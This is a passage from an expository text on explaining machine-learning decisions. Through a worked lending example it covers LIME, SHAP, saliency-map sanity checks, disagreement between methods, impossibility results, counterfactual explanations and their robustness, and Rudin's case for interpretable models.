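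The discovery was also partly luck, because the researchers on the pneumonia project had included readable rules to compare them with the neural networks, not to audit the networks. If they had compared only neural networks, they might have taken the most accurate one into a clinical trial.

### Bad data, badly chosen targets and opacity

We can test whether opacity caused a fault by asking whether a model that anyone could read would have the same fault. Logistic regression also learned the asthma fault, so the mistake was in the target, not in the model's opacity. The project predicted which patients would die after the usual treatment, but hospitals needed to know which patients would die if they stayed at home. More records of the same kind would have reinforced the error.

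The hospital and COVID-19 faults arose because the builders had combined data from sources with very different rates of disease. The simpler models that DeGrave and colleagues tried lost as much accuracy on outside data as the complex ones. Opacity made the faults harder to notice and left the builders unsure whether there were others, but it did not cause the faults.

The same thing could happen to the lender. Suppose the retired credit officer had required a guarantor for anyone who had defaulted before, and the guarantors covered any missed payments. People with a past default would look unusually reliable in the records, and a network trained on those records would raise their scores. The higher scores would look correct on the test loans, because those loans came from the same records. If the lender later stopped asking for guarantors, it would start losing money on these borrowers.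 If the lender had used a short formula instead of a network, a clerk would see that it awarded points for a past default and ask why.

The race studies come closest to a case where opacity was the only problem. The researchers had large datasets, complete access to their networks and a precise question, but they could not identify what the networks were using in the images. As with the lender's refusal rates, comparing groups would reveal any harm. But a hospital can only do this if it has records of its patients' race, and its radiologists cannot fill in missing records by looking at the X-rays.

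## Explanations that score each input's influence

The lender could keep its network and attach an attribution to each refusal. An attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each input variable a number for its contribution to the score, so the refused applicant might read "income −0.5, debt −0.8, years in job −0.6". According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), credit-scoring researchers mostly study two methods for producing these numbers, LIME and SHAP. Both can work by running the model many times on altered inputs, so a lender can use them on a network that none of its staff understand.

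### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". They reasoned that a model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole but still behave simply around a single case. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, runs each one through the network and records the scores. It then fits a short linear formula to those scores, counting the copies that most resemble the original most heavily. The multipliers in that formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

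Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here x is the application, z is an altered copy, f(z) is the network's score for the copy and g(z) is the formula's score. The closeness of a copy, πₓ(z), is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly closeness falls as D grows. The last term, Ω(g), penalises long formulas. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of inputs a formula could use.

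Suppose a simplified network looks at only two yes-or-no facts:

| Large debt | New job | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | −1.0 |
| No | Yes | −0.2 |
| Yes | Yes | −2.0 |

An applicant has both a large debt and a new job. The debt lowers her score by 1.8 points, but would lower it by only 1.0 if her job were not new, and no linear formula can reproduce both figures. If closeness halves with each changed fact, the best-fitting formula scores the debt at −1.53 and the new job at −0.73. If closeness falls to a tenth with each change, the scores are −1.73 and −0.93. The network is the same in both cases, and only the engineer's choice of σ differs.

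Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they already knew. They trained simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most 10 words for any review, then checked how many of those words LIME found. It found more than 90% on average. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but nobody can run the same test on the lender's network, because nobody knows which inputs it relies on.

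In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME highlight the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The method worked well here partly because anyone can recognize and name snow in a photograph. Highlighted images did not give the same help to the radiologists who looked for signs of race in X-rays.

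Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear formula may not be faithful to the model if the model is highly curved even close to the case. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits and telling the user the result. LIME also draws its copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the procedure's sources of uncertainty.

### Shapley values and SHAP

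Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To explain a model, researchers treat the inputs as the team and the output as the winnings. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, n is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when given only the inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in output from adding input i to S. The first bracket weights that change so that the sum equals the average change over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

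With two inputs, there are only two orders. If the large debt comes first, it takes away 1.0 points and the new job takes away another 1.0. If the new job comes first, it takes away 0.2 and the debt takes away 1.8. The averages are −1.4 for the debt and −0.6 for the new job, which add up to the full −2.0.

Separately, the two facts lower the applicant's score by a total of 1.2 points, so the remaining 0.8 comes from their combination. The Shapley values split this interaction equally between the two facts, which is only a convention. The lender could just as accurately report −1.0 for the debt, −0.2 for the job and −0.8 for having both.

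*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave a mathematical argument for the Shapley division. It showed that only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores add up to the model's output, an absent input gets a score of zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME with its usual settings doesn't meet all three. In the example above, its scores of −1.53 and −0.73 add up to about −2.27, although the two facts took away only 2.0 points. The theorem gives anyone who already wants one number per input with these properties a strong reason to prefer Shapley values, but it doesn't show that one number per input is enough to describe a model with interactions.

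Lundberg and Lee called their method SHAP. Its main practical difficulty is the number of sets, which is 1,048,576 for the lender's 20 inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, therefore tries only a sample of sets and fits a linear formula to the results, much as LIME does, but it weights the sets differently. With 20 inputs, a set of one or 19 inputs has a weight of 0.05, while a set of ten has a weight of about one in a million. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, the fitted multipliers are the Shapley values.

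The lender's network cannot run on an incomplete application, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other people and averages the resulting scores. The explanation therefore depends on which people are chosen.

### One refusal, several correct explanations

The lender's old formula shows how much this matters, because it has no interactions and needs no sampling. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee score each input by multiplying its weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value in the comparison group, known as the baseline. The refused applicant has an income of 4, a debt share of 0.5 and two years in her job.

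| Baseline (income, debt share, years) | Baseline's score | Income | Debt | Years in job | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (5, 0.3, 5) | 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Average approved applicant of her age (6, 0.45, 3) | 0.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| All three at zero | −1.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 | +0.4 | −0.6 |

If she is compared with the average applicant, debt is the main reason for her refusal. If she is compared with approved people of her own age, who have nearly as much debt as she does, the main reason is her income. The clerk who explained the formula on paper was in effect using the last row, where the applicant's income counts in her favour. All three rows are correct answers to different questions, and the lender has to decide which question she was asking.

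Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found the same effect with real loans. They trained a model on data from Lending Club, an American lending company, and examined its rejection of a borrower with a high income. The model estimated the borrower's risk of default at 0.28. With all applicants as the baseline, recently opened accounts added 0.10 to the risk, while credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income each added 0.00 after rounding. With only accepted applicants as the baseline, those three inputs added 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Merrick and Taly argue that the person asking for the explanation should choose the baseline, and that a rejected borrower usually wants to know how they differ from people who were accepted.

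*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) agrees that each of the usual baselines "is the right answer to a different question". *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), however, calls the usual choice arbitrary and gives an example in which an input seems to protect an applicant from rejection only because the baseline is the entire training set. An average can also be an odd baseline because, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out, there may be no real case with the average outcome. If half of a lender's applicants score 3 and half score −1, SHAP explains the difference between an applicant's score and the average of 1, which no applicant has.

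The choice matters more when inputs are correlated. Merrick and Taly describe a removal firm whose model recommends every man and no woman. In its data, every good lifter is a man. For a male applicant who lifts well, SHAP as Lundberg and Lee first defined it gives 0.05 to his sex and 0.05 to his lifting, although the model ignores lifting. The original definition fills the gaps with values from people who share the known facts, and knowing that someone lifts well reveals that he is a man. Kernel SHAP ignores this link and gives 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting. An auditor looking for discrimination would get a much clearer warning from the second explanation. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) found that when inputs are strongly correlated, taking the correlation into account greatly affects the scores.

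Averaging can also hide an important input. Merrick and Taly explained one prediction of a model that forecasts bicycle rentals and found that the hour of the day had an average score close to zero. But when they compared the prediction with other hours one at a time, the hour had the largest score in over 60% of the comparisons. It raised the forecast relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, so its positive and negative scores cancelled out in the average.

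### Saliency maps and randomisation checks

A saliency map, like those that highlighted the markers on COVID-19 X-rays, is an attribution that treats each pixel as an input. The simplest map shows the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Integrated gradients adds up these rates along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which gives sharper maps. Grad-CAM uses the last layer that preserves the layout of the image, and highlights broader regions.

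A sharp saliency map can look like a good explanation even if it doesn't depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, an object-recognition network, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting from the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as the learned weights are replaced. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, gave almost the same picture of a bird even after all the weights had been replaced.

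With integrated gradients, the ranking of pixels by signed score lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the first layers became random, but people could still see the outline of the bird. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image stays visible whatever the gradients are.

In the second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images so that they had nothing to do with the pictures. Their networks memorised over 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. The failing methods behaved like edge detectors, which trace outlines in an image without using a model.

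*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result of the first check depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, almost any map will highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for one with random weights. This shows that a method can fail the original check and still depend on the model in some tasks. It does not make guided backpropagation safe for a chest X-ray, where a doctor doesn't know in advance which part of the picture determined the output. Passing such a check is also a low standard, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

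### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the 25, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against the denial in another.

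The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on seven facts about defendants in the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 facts each. For a network that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation).

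They also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient multiplied by input in only 7%. Many gave reasons unrelated to the case, such as a method's theory or how recent it was. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and another 36% had no way to resolve them.

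Some disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. For the lender's formula, the gradient is 0.5 for income, −4 for debt and 0.2 for years in the job for every applicant. The gradient ranks debt first because a one-unit change in debt share has the largest effect. SHAP ranks income first when the baseline is approved people of the applicant's age. A data scientist who knows this can use both rankings, but the applicant will probably receive only one and cannot tell from it that the other exists.

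More recent comparisons find more agreement between LIME and SHAP, at least in general patterns. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two versions of SHAP on German Credit. All three methods associated low savings with bad credit risk and tended to give longer loans higher risk scores, but they differed on which loan amounts mattered most. This is compatible with the results of Krishna and colleagues, because methods can agree on what usually raises risk and still rank the reasons differently for one person.

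*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, found that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten inputs. But the two methods' rankings of those eight were only weakly related, which could have been due to chance. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. The paper's recommendation to combine the lists of inputs rather than average the scores is sensible for a lender that uses both methods.

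Researchers also disagree about which method is more stable. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found LIME's explanations noisier than SHAP's. On German Credit, LIME's stability ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the type of model. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested a neural network on census data and found LIME more robust than SHAP, with scores of 17.8 and 13.5. DeepLIFT, a method designed for neural networks, scored 85.0. The two studies use different measures and models, so neither establishes which method would be more stable for the lender's network.

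One response is to train models so that explanation methods agree about them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes this and treats the amount of disagreement as something an engineer can adjust. The lender would then not have to choose between methods, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that when inputs are strongly correlated, no method can rank them in a way that is faithful, stable and complete. The proofs were checked by computer. If income and home value carry nearly the same information, for example, one training run may produce a network that relies on income and the next may produce one that relies on home value. A ranking that is faithful to each network would have to change between runs, so it would not be stable.

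### Testing attributions without an answer key

Researchers compare attribution methods with each other as a substitute for comparing them with the truth. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that no correct attribution exists to measure against, and that people use attributions for purposes as different as debugging and regulatory compliance, which call for different tests. Exact Shapley values satisfy nearly all the mathematical properties in its table. But as the two-fact example showed, a method can have every property on a list and still leave out the interaction.

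Researchers can sometimes test an attribution method by making a known change to the input and checking whether the features affected by the change get high scores. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for features inside a language model, using 100 pairs of texts that differed by a small edit. SHAP identified the affected features with an AUC of 0.79 when the edit inserted something, but only 0.52, close to guessing, when the edit removed something. The test was itself noisy, since the signal that SHAP was explaining moved in the expected direction for only 70% to 77% of the edits.

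Another approach is to make the explanation predict. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) plots each input's SHAP or LIME scores against its values, draws a curve through the points, and uses the curves as a predictor. For the lender's formula, the SHAP curves are straight lines that add up to exactly the right score. For the network with two facts they could not reproduce the scores, because the effect of debt depends on the job. (Whether an explanation helps the person who reads it is yet another matter, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that common technical measures do not track the quality of human decisions.)

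### The impossibility theorem

People often want to use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that SHAP and similar methods cannot reliably support such predictions. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the inputs do not interact, each one gets the score it would get on its own.

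Suppose a network uses only the applicant's debt share. Her score is −0.6 and the average score is 1.3, so every complete method must attribute −1.9 to her debt. In one such network, the score falls steadily as debt rises, so paying off some of her debt would raise her score. In another, the score is lowest at a debt share of 0.45 and then rises slightly. Her share is 0.5, so paying off a little would lower her score. Both networks can have the same average, and her attribution is then the same in both.

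The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. If a rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to recognise networks of the first sort at least 80% of the time, its guaranteed rate for the second sort cannot exceed 20%. Guessing without the scores could do as well. The same limit applies to judging whether the network responds to an input at all, so a score of zero does not prove that it ignores postcodes.

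The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, although Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar proof works for inputs with more than a few distinct values. It also assumes that the baseline includes people outside the range of change in question. Most importantly, the model must be flexible enough to follow one pattern near the applicant and a different one elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do. The theorem does not apply if the model is known to be linear. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which correctly give the effect of a sufficiently small change.

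This result concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data may behave much better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on five datasets of ordinary records, including one on credit approval, and three datasets of images. For each dataset, they trained 10 networks and examined 20 cases. They used the methods to judge whether raising or lowering an input by up to 10% of its range would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the ordinary records, but no method did well on images.

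These experiments answer much of the objection, but they test a use that Lundberg and Lee's theorem does not cover. Shapley values divide the gap between a score and the average score among the inputs. It is a mistake to read "debt −0.8" as advice to pay off debt, although that reading happens to be right for a linear formula.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. They calculate that, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether a 5% change in ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%. That many runs of the lender's network take 242 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. Counterfactual explanations start from the same kind of question and state what would have had to differ for the decision to change.

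### Repairs, and the case for simpler models

Some critics want to repair Shapley values. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) reports that SHAP can give the highest score to an input that is irrelevant to a prediction and zero to a critical one. It attributes this to the rule for valuing a set of inputs, v(S), and not to Shapley's way of dividing the total. SHAP values a set by the average output when those inputs are known. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a logic-based replacement, built on whether a set of facts guarantees the decision regardless of the other facts. This would suit an applicant who wants to know which facts settled her case, but it would still give her one number per input, so it would have to divide joint effects somehow.

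Another fix is to score groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but scores for whole groups can succeed. For the applicant with a large debt and a new job, the pair would get a single score of −2.0, and nobody would have to split the interaction between the two inputs. But the lender would have to choose which of the 190 possible pairs, or larger groups, to report.

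Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, attribute the problem to the models. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might decide other cases more than the decision alone does. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees whose depth has a known limit. (A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the maximum number of questions.) Gradients are likewise informative only if there is a limit on how quickly they can change from one case to the next.

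An explanation counts as "informative" if it rules out even one pattern of decisions. This is a low bar, which makes the negative results striking but limits what the positive ones show. For example, a SHAP explanation of a decision tree known to ask at most 50 questions is informative in this sense, but it might tell the applicant almost nothing. The negative results also apply to a reader who knows nothing else about the model, whereas the lender's engineers can run their network as often as they like.

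Günther and colleagues accept that these limits may matter little to an engineer looking for bugs. They worry more about legal and safety-critical uses, where people expect reliable explanations. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has called for an end to post-hoc explanations in such settings. People who control a model or its explanations can also manipulate attributions to make them look harmless. Günther and colleagues suggest also telling recipients how stable the model is around their case. If the lender could guarantee that no small change in debt would reverse the direction of its effect, the applicant could learn more from "debt −0.8" than she can now. To give that guarantee, the lender would have to test the network on inputs close to her application or train it under constraints that keep it smooth.

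## Explanations that say what would have changed the decision

An applicant who reads "debt −0.8" still doesn't know what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation tells her, for example, "If you had earned 52,000 instead of 40,000, we would have approved you." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give such statements to anyone who asks about an automated decision. They wanted to help a person understand why the decision went against her, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better result. They argued that none of these aims requires explaining what happens inside the model.

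Counterfactuals are also easier to check than attributions. The lender only has to run the altered application through its network once and see whether it passes. (Language models need this check, since Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that the counterfactuals they offer for their own predictions usually change the input far too much or too little.)

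### Finding the nearest approval

Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the parameters. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They keep the parameters fixed and adjust the application, looking for the altered version x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, and y′ is the score the applicant needs, which is 0 for this lender. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises moving away from the real application. The search raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to y′.

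For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k. Half the people in the data fall within this distance of the median. Dividing by MADₖ puts incomes and years on a common scale.

Under the lender's old formula, the refused applicant needs another 0.6 points. Suppose the deviations are 15,000 for income, 0.1 for debt share and 3 for years in the job. Any of these changes would bring her score to 0:

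| Change | Deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 more income | 15,000 | 0.8 |
| Debt share lower by 0.15 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Three more years in the job | 3 | 1.0 |

Raising her income is the nearest change that would have changed the decision, so the lender tells her about income. Combining 6,000 more income with 18 more months in the job has a distance of 0.9, which is farther than changing income alone. The search approaches the same answer as λ increases. It leaves her application unchanged when λ is 1, but raises her income by about 10,700 when λ is 10 and by about 11,900 when λ is 100.

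### "Nearest" depends on other people

A second lender could apply the same formula to the same woman but have customers with more similar incomes and more varied debts. If its deviations are 10,000, 0.2 and 3, the distances become 1.2, 0.75 and 1.0, and it tells her to reduce her debts. At a third lender with the same formula but deviations of 10,000, 0.1 and 6, the distances are 1.2, 1.5 and 0.5, so it tells her to stay in her job.

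The nearest approval also depends on how the distance combines changes. If the first lender squared each scaled change before adding them up, the nearest approval would require about 6,200 more in income, a debt share lower by 0.02 and one more year in the job. Wachter and colleagues prefer the unsquared version because it tends to change few inputs, which makes the explanation easier to follow.

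They show how a poor choice of distance measure can fail, using a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One student had an average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unscaled squared distances, the method calculated that the student needed a grade average of 8.4 to get an average prediction, though such averages normally stop at about 4. With distances scaled by the median absolute deviation, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score had to rise to 34.9.

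Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that no scale taken only from the data can be right, because what matters to the applicant is the money, effort and time a change would require. One response is for the lender to ask her about these. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found, in a study with 41 participants, that distances weighted for each person closely matched the options people preferred. Barocas and colleagues worry that a lender trying to respect her autonomy would invade her privacy, because it would need to know about her health, family and plans to give suitable advice. But she can state a few limits, such as how much more she could earn, without telling the lender why.

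### Who chooses among the answers

Even a fixed model usually has many valid counterfactuals for a single applicant. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one applicant from an Australian credit dataset and got very different explanations. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual and finds that the concise ones may not exist for a given case and that those that always exist can be numerous.

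The organisation that makes the decision normally also makes this choice. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats that as an opportunity for abuse. Barocas and colleagues give a plausible example. Lenders set interest rates as well as deciding who gets a loan, so a lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for the expensive loan that earns it the most, without mentioning that a different change would qualify her for a cheap one.

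Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, which would make the recipients harder to steer. But each counterfactual also reveals something about the model. Anyone who knows that the lender uses a weighted sum could use the three in the table to work out exactly which applications it approves. Three counterfactuals would reveal much less about a network with 20 inputs, but a company that guards its model will still want to limit how many it gives. Barocas and colleagues therefore ask that organisations at least disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the recipient's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

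### Changes that a person cannot make

An unrestricted search can return impossible values. In the law-school data, race could only be 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Researchers who study algorithmic recourse, a person's ability to reverse an automated decision through their own actions, therefore restrict the search to changes the person could make.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) scores each input by the fraction of achievable changes to it that would reverse the decision. Suppose the refused applicant could raise her income by up to 10,000, lower her debt share by up to 0.2 in steps of 0.05, and wait up to a year. Income and years in the job both score 0, because no change she could make to either would get her the loan. Debt share scores 0.5, because two of the four possible reductions would. The "nearest" counterfactual would not have helped her,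 because it required a larger rise in income than she could achieve.

For some people every input scores 0, so either they must change several inputs together or nothing they can do will change the decision. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) tested models that predict reoffending and found that 17.3% of the defendants predicted to reoffend would have received the same prediction even with a cleared criminal history. The models relied instead on these defendants' age at release and history of drug abuse. Advice can't help them, but they have good reason to want to know that nothing they do will change the prediction.

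Restricting the search to achievable changes can also hide discrimination. In the law-school data, the counterfactuals for two Black students showed that they would have got an average prediction if they had scored higher on the exam and been white, so the network was using race. With that restriction, the explanation would have included only the exam score. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant.

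### Changing one input moves others

A counterfactual assumes that everything else stays the same. If the refused applicant changes employers to earn the extra 12,000, her years in the job fall from two to zero, which takes 0.4 points off her score. The lender refuses her again, with a score of −0.4. The explanation mentioned only income, so she had no warning. If she instead stays for two more years and gets raises totalling 4,000, her score reaches 0. Barocas and colleagues use the same choice between a new job and a raise to show that inputs do not correspond neatly to actions.

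In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) propose searching for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest altered application. In their example, a bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings comes to at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short, so an ordinary counterfactual would be a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But people in the example save 30% of their salary, so a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the applicant's savings, and the two increases together are enough for approval.

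They also tried the method on 50 people whom a model had rated as bad risks in the German Credit data. The changes suggested by ordinary counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than theirs with one type of model and 65% more with another. For one 32-year-old man, the ordinary method's advice was in effect to wait six years, while theirs was to wait one year and borrow $800 less.

These savings depend on knowing what causes what. Karimi and colleagues assumed a simple diagram of causes for four inputs and estimated the strength of each link from the data. The lender would need such a diagram for all 20 of its inputs, and mistakes in it would produce bad advice. Wachter and colleagues left causes out for this reason. Leaving them out is reasonable when looking for errors in a person's records, since correcting a wrong figure doesn't change the others, but risky when she is about to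 change jobs.

### Advice that fails when the model changes

The applicant needs time to act, and the lender may retrain its network in the meantime. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tested how often counterfactuals remain valid after such changes. The researchers trained small networks on four datasets, generated counterfactuals, and checked each one against 200 changed versions of the network that had produced it. Some versions had a new random seed, some used slightly different training data, and others had a different design or small random changes to their parameters.

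On HELOC, a dataset of credit applications, counterfactuals found by Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid for only 52% of the changed networks on average. Yet none of the eight kinds of change altered more than 5% of a network's predictions on average. The advice is fragile because it describes the smallest change that brings the applicant to the approval threshold, a score of exactly 0. A new model that scores her even slightly lower will reject her.

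The obvious remedy is to add a safety margin. If the lender aimed for a score of 0.3, the applicant would need 18,000 more in income instead of 12,000. RobX, the most robust method in the comparison, moves the advice towards a real case that the model firmly approves. On the HELOC dataset, its counterfactuals stayed valid after almost every change to the model, but they were two to three times as far from the original application. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) instead looks for changes that work for a set of plausible models, and lets the user choose how strongly the models must agree.

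Some methods mathematically guarantee that counterfactuals will stay valid when the model changes, but only for the kind of change the methods were designed to handle. On breast-cancer data, one method designed for small parameter changes kept 94% of its counterfactuals valid under such changes, but only 11% when the network was retrained from a new seed. On HELOC, the same method kept 95% valid across all the kinds of change tested, and its counterfactuals were closer to the original inputs than the basic method's. Lenders would therefore have to test a method on their own data and with their own way of retraining.

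The applicant's circumstances may change even if the model doesn't. Suppose she pays off a loan to bring her debt share down to 0.35, but interest rates rise and her share ends up at 0.40, which gives her a score of −0.2. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which the model stayed fixed and advice failed more often when trends in the data were stronger. This was true even of advice from methods designed to be robust.

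Advice can also stop working because people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a model that screens applicants for programming jobs and favours people who are active on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Rejected applicants who hear this can use a tool that posts something every day. Once enough of them do, activity no longer indicates skill, and the retrained model ignores it. In a test based on real college grades, the model's acceptance rate for people who followed the advice fell by nearly 80% after retraining. The researchers had made the superficial change the easier one, so the figure shows how bad the problem can get, not how common it is. Karimi and colleagues' approach failed in the same way, because it also looks for the easiest way to change the prediction. Advice that improved people's real qualifications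 still worked after retraining.

Wachter and colleagues suggested that the lender agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. This would protect the applicant if the model is retrained, without anyone having to predict what the new model would decide. The lender would bear the risk, so it would have a reason to recommend only changes that make people better borrowers. Otherwise it might have to lend to someone who had lowered her debt share by moving a loan into her husband's name.

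### Grounds to contest a decision

The explanation that best helps an applicant get her next loan may not help her challenge the last refusal. Suppose again that the data broker had reported the applicant's debt share as 0.5 when it was really 0.3. The nearest counterfactual would be about income, so she would check her income, find it correct and have no reason to look at the debt figure. If the lender told her instead that it would have approved her with a debt share of 0.35, she would spot the mistake at once.

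Barocas and colleagues trace this conflict to two ideas of what a lender owes the people it refuses. If it owes them guidance, it should mention whatever is easiest to change, but if it owes them a justification, it should mention whatever counted most against them, even if they can never change it. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals are not enough for understanding how a system works and do not provide the statistical evidence needed to judge whether it is fair.

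A counterfactual can still expose an absurd rule, such as a penalty for not using capital letters. But an applicant who learns that a debt share of 0.35 would have changed the decision can't judge from that whether the lender is right to weigh debt so heavily. To argue about that, she or someone acting for her would need to see the rule itself. With the four-number formula, they could also work out every counterfactual without the lender's help.

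## Models built to be understood from the start

Instead of explaining its network, the lender could replace it with an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to work through the whole calculation. Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for using such models whenever the stakes are high.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if an explanation matched a black box in every case, an organisation could use the explanation instead. She adds that if it matches in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

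An explanation can also match a model's output for the wrong reasons. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in American data. A fairly accurate "explanation" could therefore attribute a prediction of arrest to a person being black, even if the model never uses race. Rudin thinks ProPublica's reporters made this mistake with the COMPAS risk tool. They fitted a linear model to its scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and it may depend on race only through age and criminal history.

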